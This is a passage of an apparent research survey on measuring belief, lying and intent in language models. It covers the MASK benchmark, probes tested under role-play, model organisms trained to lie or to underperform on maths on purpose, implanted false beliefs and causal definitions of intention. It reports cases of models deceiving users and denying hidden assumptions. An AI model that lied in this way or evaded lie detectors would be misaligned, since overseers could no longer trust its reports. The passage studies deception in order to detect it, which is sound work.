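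An experiment could combine the two approaches. Suppose a model has to decide whether a lorry may cross a bridge. The researcher varies the evidence by changing the inspection report, and separately varies the stakes by making the load either gravel or schoolchildren. She records the model's decision and the probe's reading for "the bridge will hold". A belief should change with the report but not with the load, even if the decision changes with both. If the reading also changes with the load, it looks more like acceptance than belief.

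The difficulty is that the prompts would differ, and Poulis and colleagues found that a single added question can change the truth direction. Before interpreting a changed reading as a changed attitude, the researcher would have to check the probe on known facts under every version of the prompt. Even that would not be enough for a model trained to conceal what it believes, since activation probes do much worse on such models, as Cooney (2026) found in *Did you lie?*

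## Testing belief probes with role-play and trained lies

Lies are the natural test of any measure of belief, because when a model says what it believes, a probe that reads the belief gives the same results as one that only predicts the answer. Suppose the airline's chatbot represents the ticket as non-refundable but tells the customer it is refundable. A belief probe should mark "the ticket is refundable" as false, while a probe that tracks what the model is about to say will mark it as true.

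Here, lying means asserting something one believes to be false, so an honest mistake is not a lie. Many definitions also require an intention to mislead, which needs separate evidence.

### The MASK benchmark

To tell whether a model's statement is a lie, an evaluator has to find out what the model believes, and can't rely on what it says in the same conversation. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks about the belief separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. The benchmark also asks about the same claim neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no claims it uses two indirect questions to check that the model's related answers agree. A second language model converts every reply into a position on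 the claim, and a program compares the positions.

| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest, with an accurate belief |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie, with an accurate belief |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest, with an inaccurate belief |
| Inconsistent | Either | No belief, so no lie |

Ren and colleagues build the intention to mislead into the scenarios and don't test for it in each reply. They also avoid prompts that claim "new evidence suggests" something, because these might change the model's belief, and a false reply would then be a mistake rather than a lie.

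In early 2025, the ten models listed in the results lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The lower honesty scores may come partly from the scoring method, because a model with no consistent belief can't count as lying, and smaller models failed the consistency checks more often.

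To check their labels, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its earlier replies in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its reports of lying matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. They note that the model may sometimes have stayed in the character that the original prompt gave it.

MASK assumes that the model answers neutral questions sincerely. This is reasonable for questions about poverty statistics, but a model trained to hide something would presumably hide it from a neutral questioner too. MASK also judges a statement made in one conversation by a belief found in another, but Smolin and Wilder's branching test showed that two instances of a model can reach different conclusions about the same case.

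### Whose belief?

Suppose a user tells a model to play a flat-earther and asks whether the Earth is a globe, and the model says no. To label this answer sincere or a lie, an evaluator must first choose whose beliefs to compare it with. The answer is sincere if judged by the flat-earther's beliefs, but a lie if judged by those of the model's default assistant character. If the evaluator uses the beliefs of the model instance in that conversation, the label depends on whether the prompt changed what that instance believes.

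In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" for what an interpretationist would call a belief, which lets him set aside whether models really believe anything. The harder question is what has these quasi-beliefs. Chalmers rejects the model, partly because it behaves so differently in different conversations. He also rejects the hardware, because a data centre in New York may process one message and one in Texas the next. He settles on the thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before, even if the company switches models halfway through.

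Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, agree with most of this but think that switching models brings in a new mind. As a network processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every word and uses them to produce later words. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction after 101 words or word pieces draws on 64,000 links to results stored at earlier positions. Beckmann and Butlin argue that these links carry belief-like states through the conversation. A different model can't use the stored results and has to compute its own from the text. This is a good reason for anyone using probes to prefer the instance to the thread, since a probe fitted to one network doesn't work on another's activations.

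The instance may still be too large a unit to attribute beliefs to. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that if an instruction to act as a villain instantly inverts a model's quasi-beliefs, they look less like psychological states than like predictions that depend heavily on context. One response is to attribute beliefs to the persona. Keeling and Street (2026) defend the view that the characters a model simulates can have minds and beliefs, against Jonathan Birch, who regards such characters as projections by the user.

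Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" to mean a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that recurs across conversations, as distinct from a shallow role. They consider the default assistant the clearest example. Another may be "Aura", a persona that says it is conscious and is named after a character Chalmers describes. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation that had drawn the model Qwen 3 32B into the Aura persona. They then shifted the stored results for the model's own earlier replies towards the assistant persona, without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited model always called itself a "language model". The experiment is small, but it suggests that a persona persists in the network's internal state as well as in the text of the conversation.

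This leaves Beckmann and Butlin with three serious candidates for a mind, and they don't choose among them: the whole instance, the part of an instance in which one persona is active, and the mechanisms that produce a persona in every conversation where it appears. The evidence they cite about belief is mixed. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction separating true from false claims depended on the active persona. Sturgeon and colleagues found that convincing historical roles, such as Charles Darwin, left a model's representations of truth largely intact. Those representations changed more in models with emergent misalignment, a broad change of character that can follow training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code.

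### Probes under role-play

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this ambiguity by defining a model's default belief as whatever its helpful-assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Any statement that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if the character the model is playing would mean it sincerely. The reason is practical, since a user who is told that the Moon landing was staged gets the same misinformation whether or not the character believes it.

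The researchers wrote prompts for 15 characters whose views contradict established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each character had about 100 yes-or-no questions. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question once as the assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. To confirm the default belief, the researchers sampled five answers to each question from the assistant and discarded questions it got wrong.

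In this arrangement, every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true answer follows the assistant's, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompts instead of detecting lies. The researchers therefore built a second version in which both answers follow the character's prompt. For the flat-earther, the probe now has to separate "the Earth is a globe" from "the Earth is flat" after the same instruction.

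They also built three tests for confounders, properties that usually accompany truth and that a probe may have learned to detect instead. In each test, the true answer lacks the property and the false answer has it.

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model becomes more likely to give a wrong answer to the next question.
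- **Persona belief.** The prompt gives the model a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not express it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, (13), breaks the formatting rule, and the false answer, [11], obeys it.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The score is concordance, which here is the share of pairs in which the probe ranks the true answer above the false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranks the false answer higher. The rows are labelled by training data because that is the main difference between the probes. The first row is the team's new probe, and the third is their adaptation of the second to a chat format. The other eight probes come from earlier work.

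| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in chat format, plus forced wrong answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple facts as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
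| Scenarios with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
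| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Most of the earlier probes score well in the first column, but several score much lower in the second. The "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.901 to 0.328, which means that it usually ranks the character's falsehood above the truth once the prompt no longer reveals the answer.

The compliance column suggests one reason. The probe that scored 0.032 separated the answers almost perfectly but ranked them the wrong way round, as it would if it had learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. Models normally follow instructions and tell the truth at the same time, so ordinary training data can't show which of the two a probe has learned to detect. The probe in the last row is an exception, but it ranked every pair wrongly on the persona-belief test and did far worse than chance in the first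 column.

The new probe was trained on statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and on questions where the prompt forces the model to give the wrong answer, with labels that follow the facts. These questions break the correlation between truth and both compliance and likelihood, so the probe's perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. The role-play results are better evidence, because none of the 15 characters appeared in its training data. It never scored below 0.900 across all three models and both arrangements of the prompts. It scored lowest on fictional characters, perhaps because a claim about a fictional world can be true in the story and false outside it.

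There are probably more confounders. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something other than these three properties must have lowered its score.

The new probe's success is also evidence about whose belief the activations encode, because at least one direction in the network still separates the assistant's answers from the character's while the model reads the character's prompt. This fits Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that roles are shallow. It doesn't contradict Lampinen and colleagues, because a network may contain one direction that follows the active persona and another that does not. But the experiments used single questions and explicit instructions, and a model may change more deeply when it drifts into a persona over a long conversation.

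Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about belief from the result. In the version with a shared prompt, the researchers inserted the true answers, so the probe was reading the model's response to text the model would not have written. They also discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so its default belief always matched the facts. The test therefore can't separate the assistant's beliefs from common knowledge, and Marks and Tegmark's experiments have the same limitation.

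### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested detectors on models told to lie in their prompts and on models that learned to lie in training. When the prompt tells a model to lie, a probe may pick up that instruction in the model's context, where a model that learned to lie in training has no such instruction.

For prompted lies, they used 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and about 1 trillion weights. The models answered trivia questions after one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, for reasons such as pressure, role-play or a direct order. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly after a neutral prompt. They compared four detectors:

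- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's reasoning text and its answer, but not the prompt that told it to lie.
- A probe trained on facts that followed instructions to be honest or dishonest read the activations during the answer.
- The "Did you lie?" probe read the activations at the model's yes or no to that question.
- A classifier used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions.

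All four methods worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging, because a method that worked only on weak models would be of little use.

To study trained lies, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-weight versions of Qwen. Some invented academic citations, some deliberately did badly at maths in English, and some assumed that the user was a woman, or a man, and denied making that assumption. When one model was asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine ending. When asked whether the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew and should deny it, then answered that it had no information.

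The table compares the three detectors that don't read the reasoning text. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranking score is the one used in the role-play experiments. All figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking, prompted lies | Ranking, trained lies |
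|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy falls further than the ranking score, which suggests that part of the problem is the threshold. Each detector flags a reply when its score passes a level that 1% of ordinary replies would reach. If trained lies score higher than honest answers but rarely reach that level, the detector misses nearly all of them. A detector that catches 10% of lies and clears 94% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even though its scores help distinguish the two. Cooney and colleagues also found a threshold discrepancy in the code of an earlier study, which had reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. When they reproduced the study and corrected the discrepancy, the figure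 fell to 73.2%.

Training also doesn't explain the whole decline. Cooney and colleagues tested untrained versions of the models with a secret about gender, giving them the original instructions in a prompt. The honesty-instruction probe and the unrelated questions did poorly on these too, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its decline on the trained models is the study's best evidence that training a model to lie makes its lies harder to detect.

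The judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, far above the others. However, the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning text showed a clear sign of the hidden belief, and the judge reads that text. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the judge would perform on models that lie without writing about it.

### The circularity of verifying beliefs

Cooney and colleagues selected examples this way because they needed to know that the models were lying. Suppose a developer trains a model to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. But it may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, with no belief involved. A good lie detector should flag only the first case, so when it doesn't flag the sentence, an evaluator who can't tell which case applies can't know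 whether the detector has failed.

This problem affects much of the earlier work. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One earlier model, trained to believe that the user was female, assumed the user was male in 23% of answers to new questions where gender mattered. The team that built another family wrote that its models probably don't think of themselves as underperforming on purpose.

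The new model organisms did better on questions unlike their training data. With a secret about gender, the older Qwen model showed the intended assumption in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. These tests matter because the training data included reasoning text, so a model could have learned to write "the user is female" as part of a script. But the researchers ran them only for the gender and maths models.

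Any such check is circular. To label a statement as a lie, the evaluator has to show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. The test cases can therefore include only lies that some method has exposed, and a detector's score on them probably overstates how well it would do on lies that remain hidden.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argued that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are valuable but seem insufficient alone. Cooney and colleagues take up several of their points. Even when a model is prompted to lie, researchers can't be sure it is lying, because a model told to play a character may sincerely adopt the character's view. Smith and colleagues suggested that reading the model's reasoning text could remedy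 this for now, but not for models whose reasoning isn't transparent.

This circularity matters less for some purposes than for others. An auditor looking for leads can use a detector that reacts to anything suspicious, and can judge it by whether it helps find bad behaviour, without verifying what the model believes. A safety argument, however, might need to show that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of escaping. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors are far from supporting such claims. Even on prompted lies, the best single-layer probe reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the stronger models they tested.

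### Implanted beliefs

Researchers can also know what a model believes by implanting the belief themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. They compared stating the claim as true in the prompt, editing the weights associated with particular facts, and synthetic document fine-tuning. This last method trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

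They judged the depth of a belief by three criteria. A deep belief should affect tasks that involve the claim only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It should survive challenges, including four rounds of debate with another model and a warning that the model had just been trained on something false. And its internal representation should resemble that of ordinary knowledge.

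Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Prompting affected the model's answers on the indirect tasks, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. Training on documents worked best, and the trained models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. This training worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so it neither clearly believed nor clearly disbelieved the law.

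Unlike the models in the role-play experiments, these models have false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted claims. In models trained on documents, the probes usually marked the false claim as true and the original fact as false. The probes therefore tracked something that changes when a model learns a falsehood, as a belief would, rather than the facts themselves.

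But prompting had much the same effect on the probes, even though the model's commitment to those claims was weak. The probes may follow whatever the context makes likely, which is the confounder that von Klinski and colleagues tested for. Alternatively, the instance may have believed its prompt and changed its mind when it read the counterarguments. Slocum and colleagues favour the view that the underlying belief never changed. Choosing between these explanations requires deciding whether the belief in question is the instance's or one that persists across conversations.

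In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and left another 20 topics alone. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to separate truth from falsehood, including implanted falsehoods. On the remaining topic, the probes could usually tell an implanted falsehood from a truth. The probes failed only on the most plausible false claims, missing every one about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

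A detectable difference doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that one of these probes relied partly on features for how normal a text seemed. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have detected the style of the training material. Similarly, a person can remember learning something from a sensational newspaper and still believe it.

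Training can also implant beliefs that aren't stated in the training data. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that when ten models were trained to produce the immediate reactions of someone with a certain core belief, their choices on other kinds of measures also shifted towards that belief. A developer therefore can't determine what a model believes just by listing the claims in its training documents.

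Implanted beliefs could still make better test cases for lie detectors. A researcher could implant a plausible falsehood, check that it affects unrelated tasks, and then give the model a reason to deny it. The denial would be true but still a lie, so only a detector that tracks belief rather than fact would flag it. The researcher's evidence for the belief would come from having implanted it and from the model's behaviour in other settings, so she wouldn't need to detect the lie to know about the belief. This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because she still has to assume that the model keeps the belief in the conversation where it denies it. That assumption is safer if she prompts the model to lie, because training it to deny the claim may also remove the belief.

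## Defining intention by cause and counterfactual

Showing that a model asserts something it disbelieves doesn't show that it intends to mislead anyone. That requires a measure of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases one on an agent's reasons for acting. Suppose Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth. More exactly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

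The test separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The payment is worth 100 to him, losing the garage costs him 20, and he doesn't care about the car. The fire therefore gives him 80, and leaving the garage alone gives him 0. If the insurer were certain to pay even without a fire, he would leave the garage alone and get 100, so he intends the payment. If the car were certain to be destroyed even without a fire, he would still prefer the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

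### Structural causal influence models

Making this precise requires a model of what causes what. Ward and colleagues use a structural causal influence model, a causal diagram with an equation for every variable except the agent's decision. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues used such models to work out which parts of the world a system trained for a given objective would have reason to influence.

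The running example is an algorithm that recommends videos and tries to maximise the time a user spends watching. It has four variables:

- The user's preference is for comedy or drama, with equal probability.
- The algorithm's decision is to show comedy, drama or addictive content. It knows the preference when it decides.
- The user watches if the content matches the preference or is addictive, and otherwise doesn't.
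- The utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 if not.

All randomness comes from factors outside the diagram, and a setting assigns a value to every one of those factors. Here there are two settings, one where the user likes comedy and one where the user likes drama. Together, the setting and the algorithm's policy determine every other variable.

An intervention replaces one of the equations. For instance, to model a user who is immune to addictive content, a researcher would replace the third equation with one in which the user watches only what matches the preference. A guarantee is also an intervention, since it replaces the equation for an outcome with a fixed value.

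The same kind of model can describe the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. The main definition uses the agent's beliefs.

### The formal definition

Let π be the policy the agent follows. The agent intentionally causes an outcome only if

E_π[ U ] ≤ E_π̂[ U with Y fixed as under π in the settings W ]

where the terms are as follows:

- **π̂ is a reference policy**, one that the agent could have followed instead. The researcher supplies a set of these, and one of them has to satisfy the inequality.
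- **Y is a set of variables**, which must include the outcome in question.
- **W lists the settings** in which each variable in Y is fixed. In those settings, the variable takes the value it would have had under π. In all others, it follows its usual equation.
- **The left side** is the agent's expected utility from its actual policy.
- **The right side** is its expected utility from the reference policy, given the guarantees.

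Finally, Y and W must be minimal, so that removing any variable or setting from them would make the inequality false. Without this requirement, Bob would count as intending to destroy the car, because guaranteeing both the payment and the car's destruction also removes his reason for the fire.

Suppose the algorithm always shows addictive content. The user then always watches, so the left side is 1. The table gives the right side for three reference policies when the researcher guarantees that the user watches in neither setting, one setting, or both.

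| Reference policy | No guarantee | Guarantee for comedy fans | Guarantee for drama fans | Guarantee for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the genre the user doesn't like | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Always show the genre the user likes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the right side reaches 1 only with both guarantees, so the minimal set contains both settings, and the algorithm intentionally causes the user to watch in each. In the second row, a guarantee for drama fans is enough, because comedy fans would watch under the reference policy anyway.

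Ward and colleagues conclude that the algorithm intentionally causes the user to watch, but the third row shows that this depends on the reference policy. Showing users what they like earns 1 without any guarantee, so the minimal set is empty. If this is the only reference policy, the algorithm intends nothing. This result makes some sense, because the pursuit of watching time explains why the algorithm shows addictive content rather than something unpopular, but not why it shows addictive content rather than what the user likes, since both earn the same. An evaluator worried about manipulation is asking about the second contrast, so she would have to choose her reference policies accordingly.

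The reference policies, the inequality and the minimal set come from an earlier definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which gives a simpler example of how the reference affects which outcomes count as intended. A man takes a job that pays $1,000, which has a utility of 5 for him, and impresses his girlfriend, which has a utility of 3. Another job pays the same and would please his parents, which has a utility of 2. Working at either job reduces his utility by 1, so the first job gives him 7 in total and the second 6. Compared with not working, he intends both the money and the good impression, because only the two together (5 + 3 = 8) would make staying at home at least as good as the job. Compared with the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would get the money either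 way.

Another example from the paper shows why the definition needs sets of outcomes. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were certain to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. A test that fixed one outcome at a time would therefore imply that he intends to kill neither. If both deaths were guaranteed, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so under the definition he intends both.

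### The best-outcome clause

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix variables in every setting at once, which identifies the variables an agent intends to affect but not the outcome it intends. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient survives, but if the patient dies, she did not intend the death. They therefore add that an agent intends a particular outcome if it intends to affect the variable, the outcome is possible given the action, and no other possible outcome of that variable would be better for the agent. This correctly identifies survival as the outcome the surgeon intends. They concede that the definition sounds odd for gambles, because it implies that a person who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, when we would normally say the person hopes to win it.

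Ward and colleagues found a case that this clause gets wrong. Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. An awake user watches for one hour if the content appeals and not at all if it doesn't, while a sleeping user's app plays for eight hours whatever the algorithm shows (the numbers are invented). Eight hours is the best possible outcome, so by the earlier definition the algorithm intends the eight hours, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend the one hour, even though it chose its content to get that hour.

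Fixing outcomes setting by setting avoids this. When the user is asleep, the app plays for eight hours under every policy, so guaranteeing that outcome changes nothing and minimality removes the setting. The settings in which the user is awake remain, and in those the algorithm intends the one hour. The same approach handles the surgeon's case without a clause about the best outcome. If the patient would certainly die without surgery, then he dies whatever the surgeon does in the settings where surgery fails, so the minimal set contains only the settings where surgery saves him.

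### Direct and oblique intent

Criminal lawyers would call everything so far direct intent, which concerns what a person aims at. The law sometimes treats foreseen side effects as intended too. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) takes a standard legal example, in which a man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the explosion will kill everyone on board. Ashton gives the insurance a utility of 100, the alternative of going shopping a utility of 1, and the deaths some negative utility. If that is −50, planting the bomb is worth 50 to the man. The possible guarantees give these results:

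- If the insurance were certain to pay out anyway, shopping would be worth 101. He intends the payment.
- If the plane were certain to explode anyway, with everything that follows, shopping would be worth 100 − 50 + 1 = 51. He intends the explosion, as a means.
- If the passengers were certain to die anyway but the plane didn't explode, shopping would be worth −49. He doesn't intend the deaths.

Few people would accept the last result as a defence to murder, and an English jury can reject it. The jury may find intention if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it, which is called oblique intent. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have partly adopted, puts acting "knowingly" in a separate category, just below acting "purposely".

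Under Ashton's formal definition, an agent that intends some outcome obliquely intends a side effect if the side effect's probability exceeds a high threshold, either given the action or given that the intended outcome occurs. The second condition covers unreliable means. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive, but they are almost certain to die if the man gets what he wants.

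The definition doesn't refer to the agent's utilities, which makes it easier to apply to a trained network. An evaluator needs to know only that the system intends some other outcome and how probable it thinks the side effect is. The airline chatbot that aims only to end conversations quickly would obliquely intend the customer's false belief if it thought its answer was almost certain to produce that belief. Most of the evaluation would then consist of measuring the system's beliefs with the methods described earlier.

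However, oblique intent covers many acts that nobody would condemn. A dentist obliquely intends a patient's pain. A father who throws his child from a burning building to save the child's life may know that the fall will cause serious injuries. The law has separate doctrines to excuse such people, so a finding of oblique intent does not establish that the act was wrong.

In a companion paper, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) uses criminal law to derive a dozen requirements for a definition of intent. Ward and colleagues check their own definition against seven of them.

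| Requirement | Illustration | Does the causal definition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result | Nobody intends a freak accident | Yes |
| The result need not be likely | An assassin shoots from so far away that he will probably miss, but hits | Yes |
| The agent's own beliefs determine what it foresees | A man plants a fake bomb that undercover police sold him as real | Yes |
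| Intent doesn't depend on success | An assassin misses | Yes, through the settings in which he would have hit |
| Necessary means are intended | A man bribes a mayor in order to expose corruption | Yes |
| Side effects can be obliquely intended | The bomb on the plane | No |
| Intending a future result takes commitment | A hunter agrees to shoot whatever comes out of the bushes | Only by treating the choice of a whole policy as a commitment |

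The fourth answer concerns the assassin who misses. His victim survives, so he has not intentionally caused a death in that setting. To find his intent, we have to ask what his policy would have caused in other settings he considered possible.

### Causes and instrumental goals

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The proof uses the fact that a minimal set excludes any setting where the outcome would have been the same under the reference policy, because guaranteeing it there would change nothing. An agent therefore never intends an outcome it believes it can't influence.

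The words "in the agent's own model" matter when that model differs from reality. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Killing the pedestrian and killing the uncle are the same event in reality but separate events in Louis's model, so when he hit the pedestrian, he intended neither the pedestrian's death nor his uncle's.

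The theorem implies that an agent doesn't intend an outcome that would have happened whatever it did. Suppose a hired killer knows that a colleague will shoot the victim if he doesn't. The victim dies under every policy open to him, so by this definition he doesn't intend the death, although most people would think he obviously does. If the model has a separate variable for whether he is the one who kills the victim, and he is paid only in that case, then he does intend to be the killer under the definition. That may be adequate for legal purposes, but it works only if the researcher thought to include the variable.

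Two other results show that the diagram alone can rule out an intention but can't establish one. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. For any diagram with such a path, an agent would intend the outcome under some equations and probabilities, but not necessarily under others.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues had found the same condition for what they call an instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive for a variable if, under every optimal policy, influencing that variable while holding the decision's other effects fixed would change the system's expected utility. In their example, an algorithm chooses posts that influence a user's opinions, which then influence which posts the user clicks on. The test compares the number of clicks the usual posts get with the number they would get if the user had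 the opinions that a different set of posts would produce. If the numbers differ, the algorithm can gain or lose clicks by shaping opinions.

This matters because much of the concern about AI risk involves instrumental goals, which a system pursues as means to something else. An incentive depends on the task and is the same for every system that performs it optimally, whereas an intention depends on why a particular system chose its policy. Still, a system can have both for exactly the same variables. A robot that fetches coffee has to acquire beans, run the espresso machine and avoid being switched off on the way. It intends all of these because it could skip any step whose result was guaranteed.

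The airline chatbot example has the same structure if the chatbot's utility depends on making a sale. The customer's false belief that the ticket is refundable lies on the path from the chatbot's answer to the purchase. If the customer were certain to believe this whatever the chatbot said, the chatbot would have no reason to lie, so it intends the false belief. If its utility depends only on ending the conversation, no path leads from the belief to its utility, and the diagram alone is enough to rule out this intention.

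### Inferring intention from behaviour

The first definition requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, which researchers find hard to measure. Ward and colleagues offer a second version that needs neither. They describe a system by a policy oracle, a function that takes any intervention on the environment and returns the policy the system would then follow. A system behaviourally intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that, when guaranteed, make the system follow a different policy. They apply this version to a CoinRun agent and to GPT-4. Unlike maximum entropy goal-directedness, which scores a system in the situations it meets, this test requires someone to change the situation.

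*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also uses this kind of adaptation to define an agent, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. Choosing right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start to choose left.

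Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method, which is based only on what a system actually does, could classify a rock as an agent if it happened to fit a pipe and block the water as well as a plug would. The rock isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat also fails the test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it do count as an agent when taken together. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Retraining would adapt the policy to new circumstances, but the finished policy is frozen and generally can't adapt by itself. Behavioural tests of a trained system may therefore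 miss a purpose that guided its training. Language models are a partial exception, because an evaluator can describe the changed circumstances in the prompt and see whether the output changes.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of intention coincide under two conditions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning its policy maximises expected utility under every possible intervention. It must also prefer its policy to the reference policy only when it gains strictly more from its own policy.

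For the proof, first suppose a guarantee makes the system switch from π to π̂. The guarantee fixes outcomes at the values π would have produced, so π still earns what it earned before. The system is optimal and chose π̂, so π̂ must now earn at least as much as π, which is the inequality in the first definition. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds. If π̂ now earns more than π, an optimal system must abandon π. If they earn the same, an optimal system can choose either, and the second condition makes it switch.

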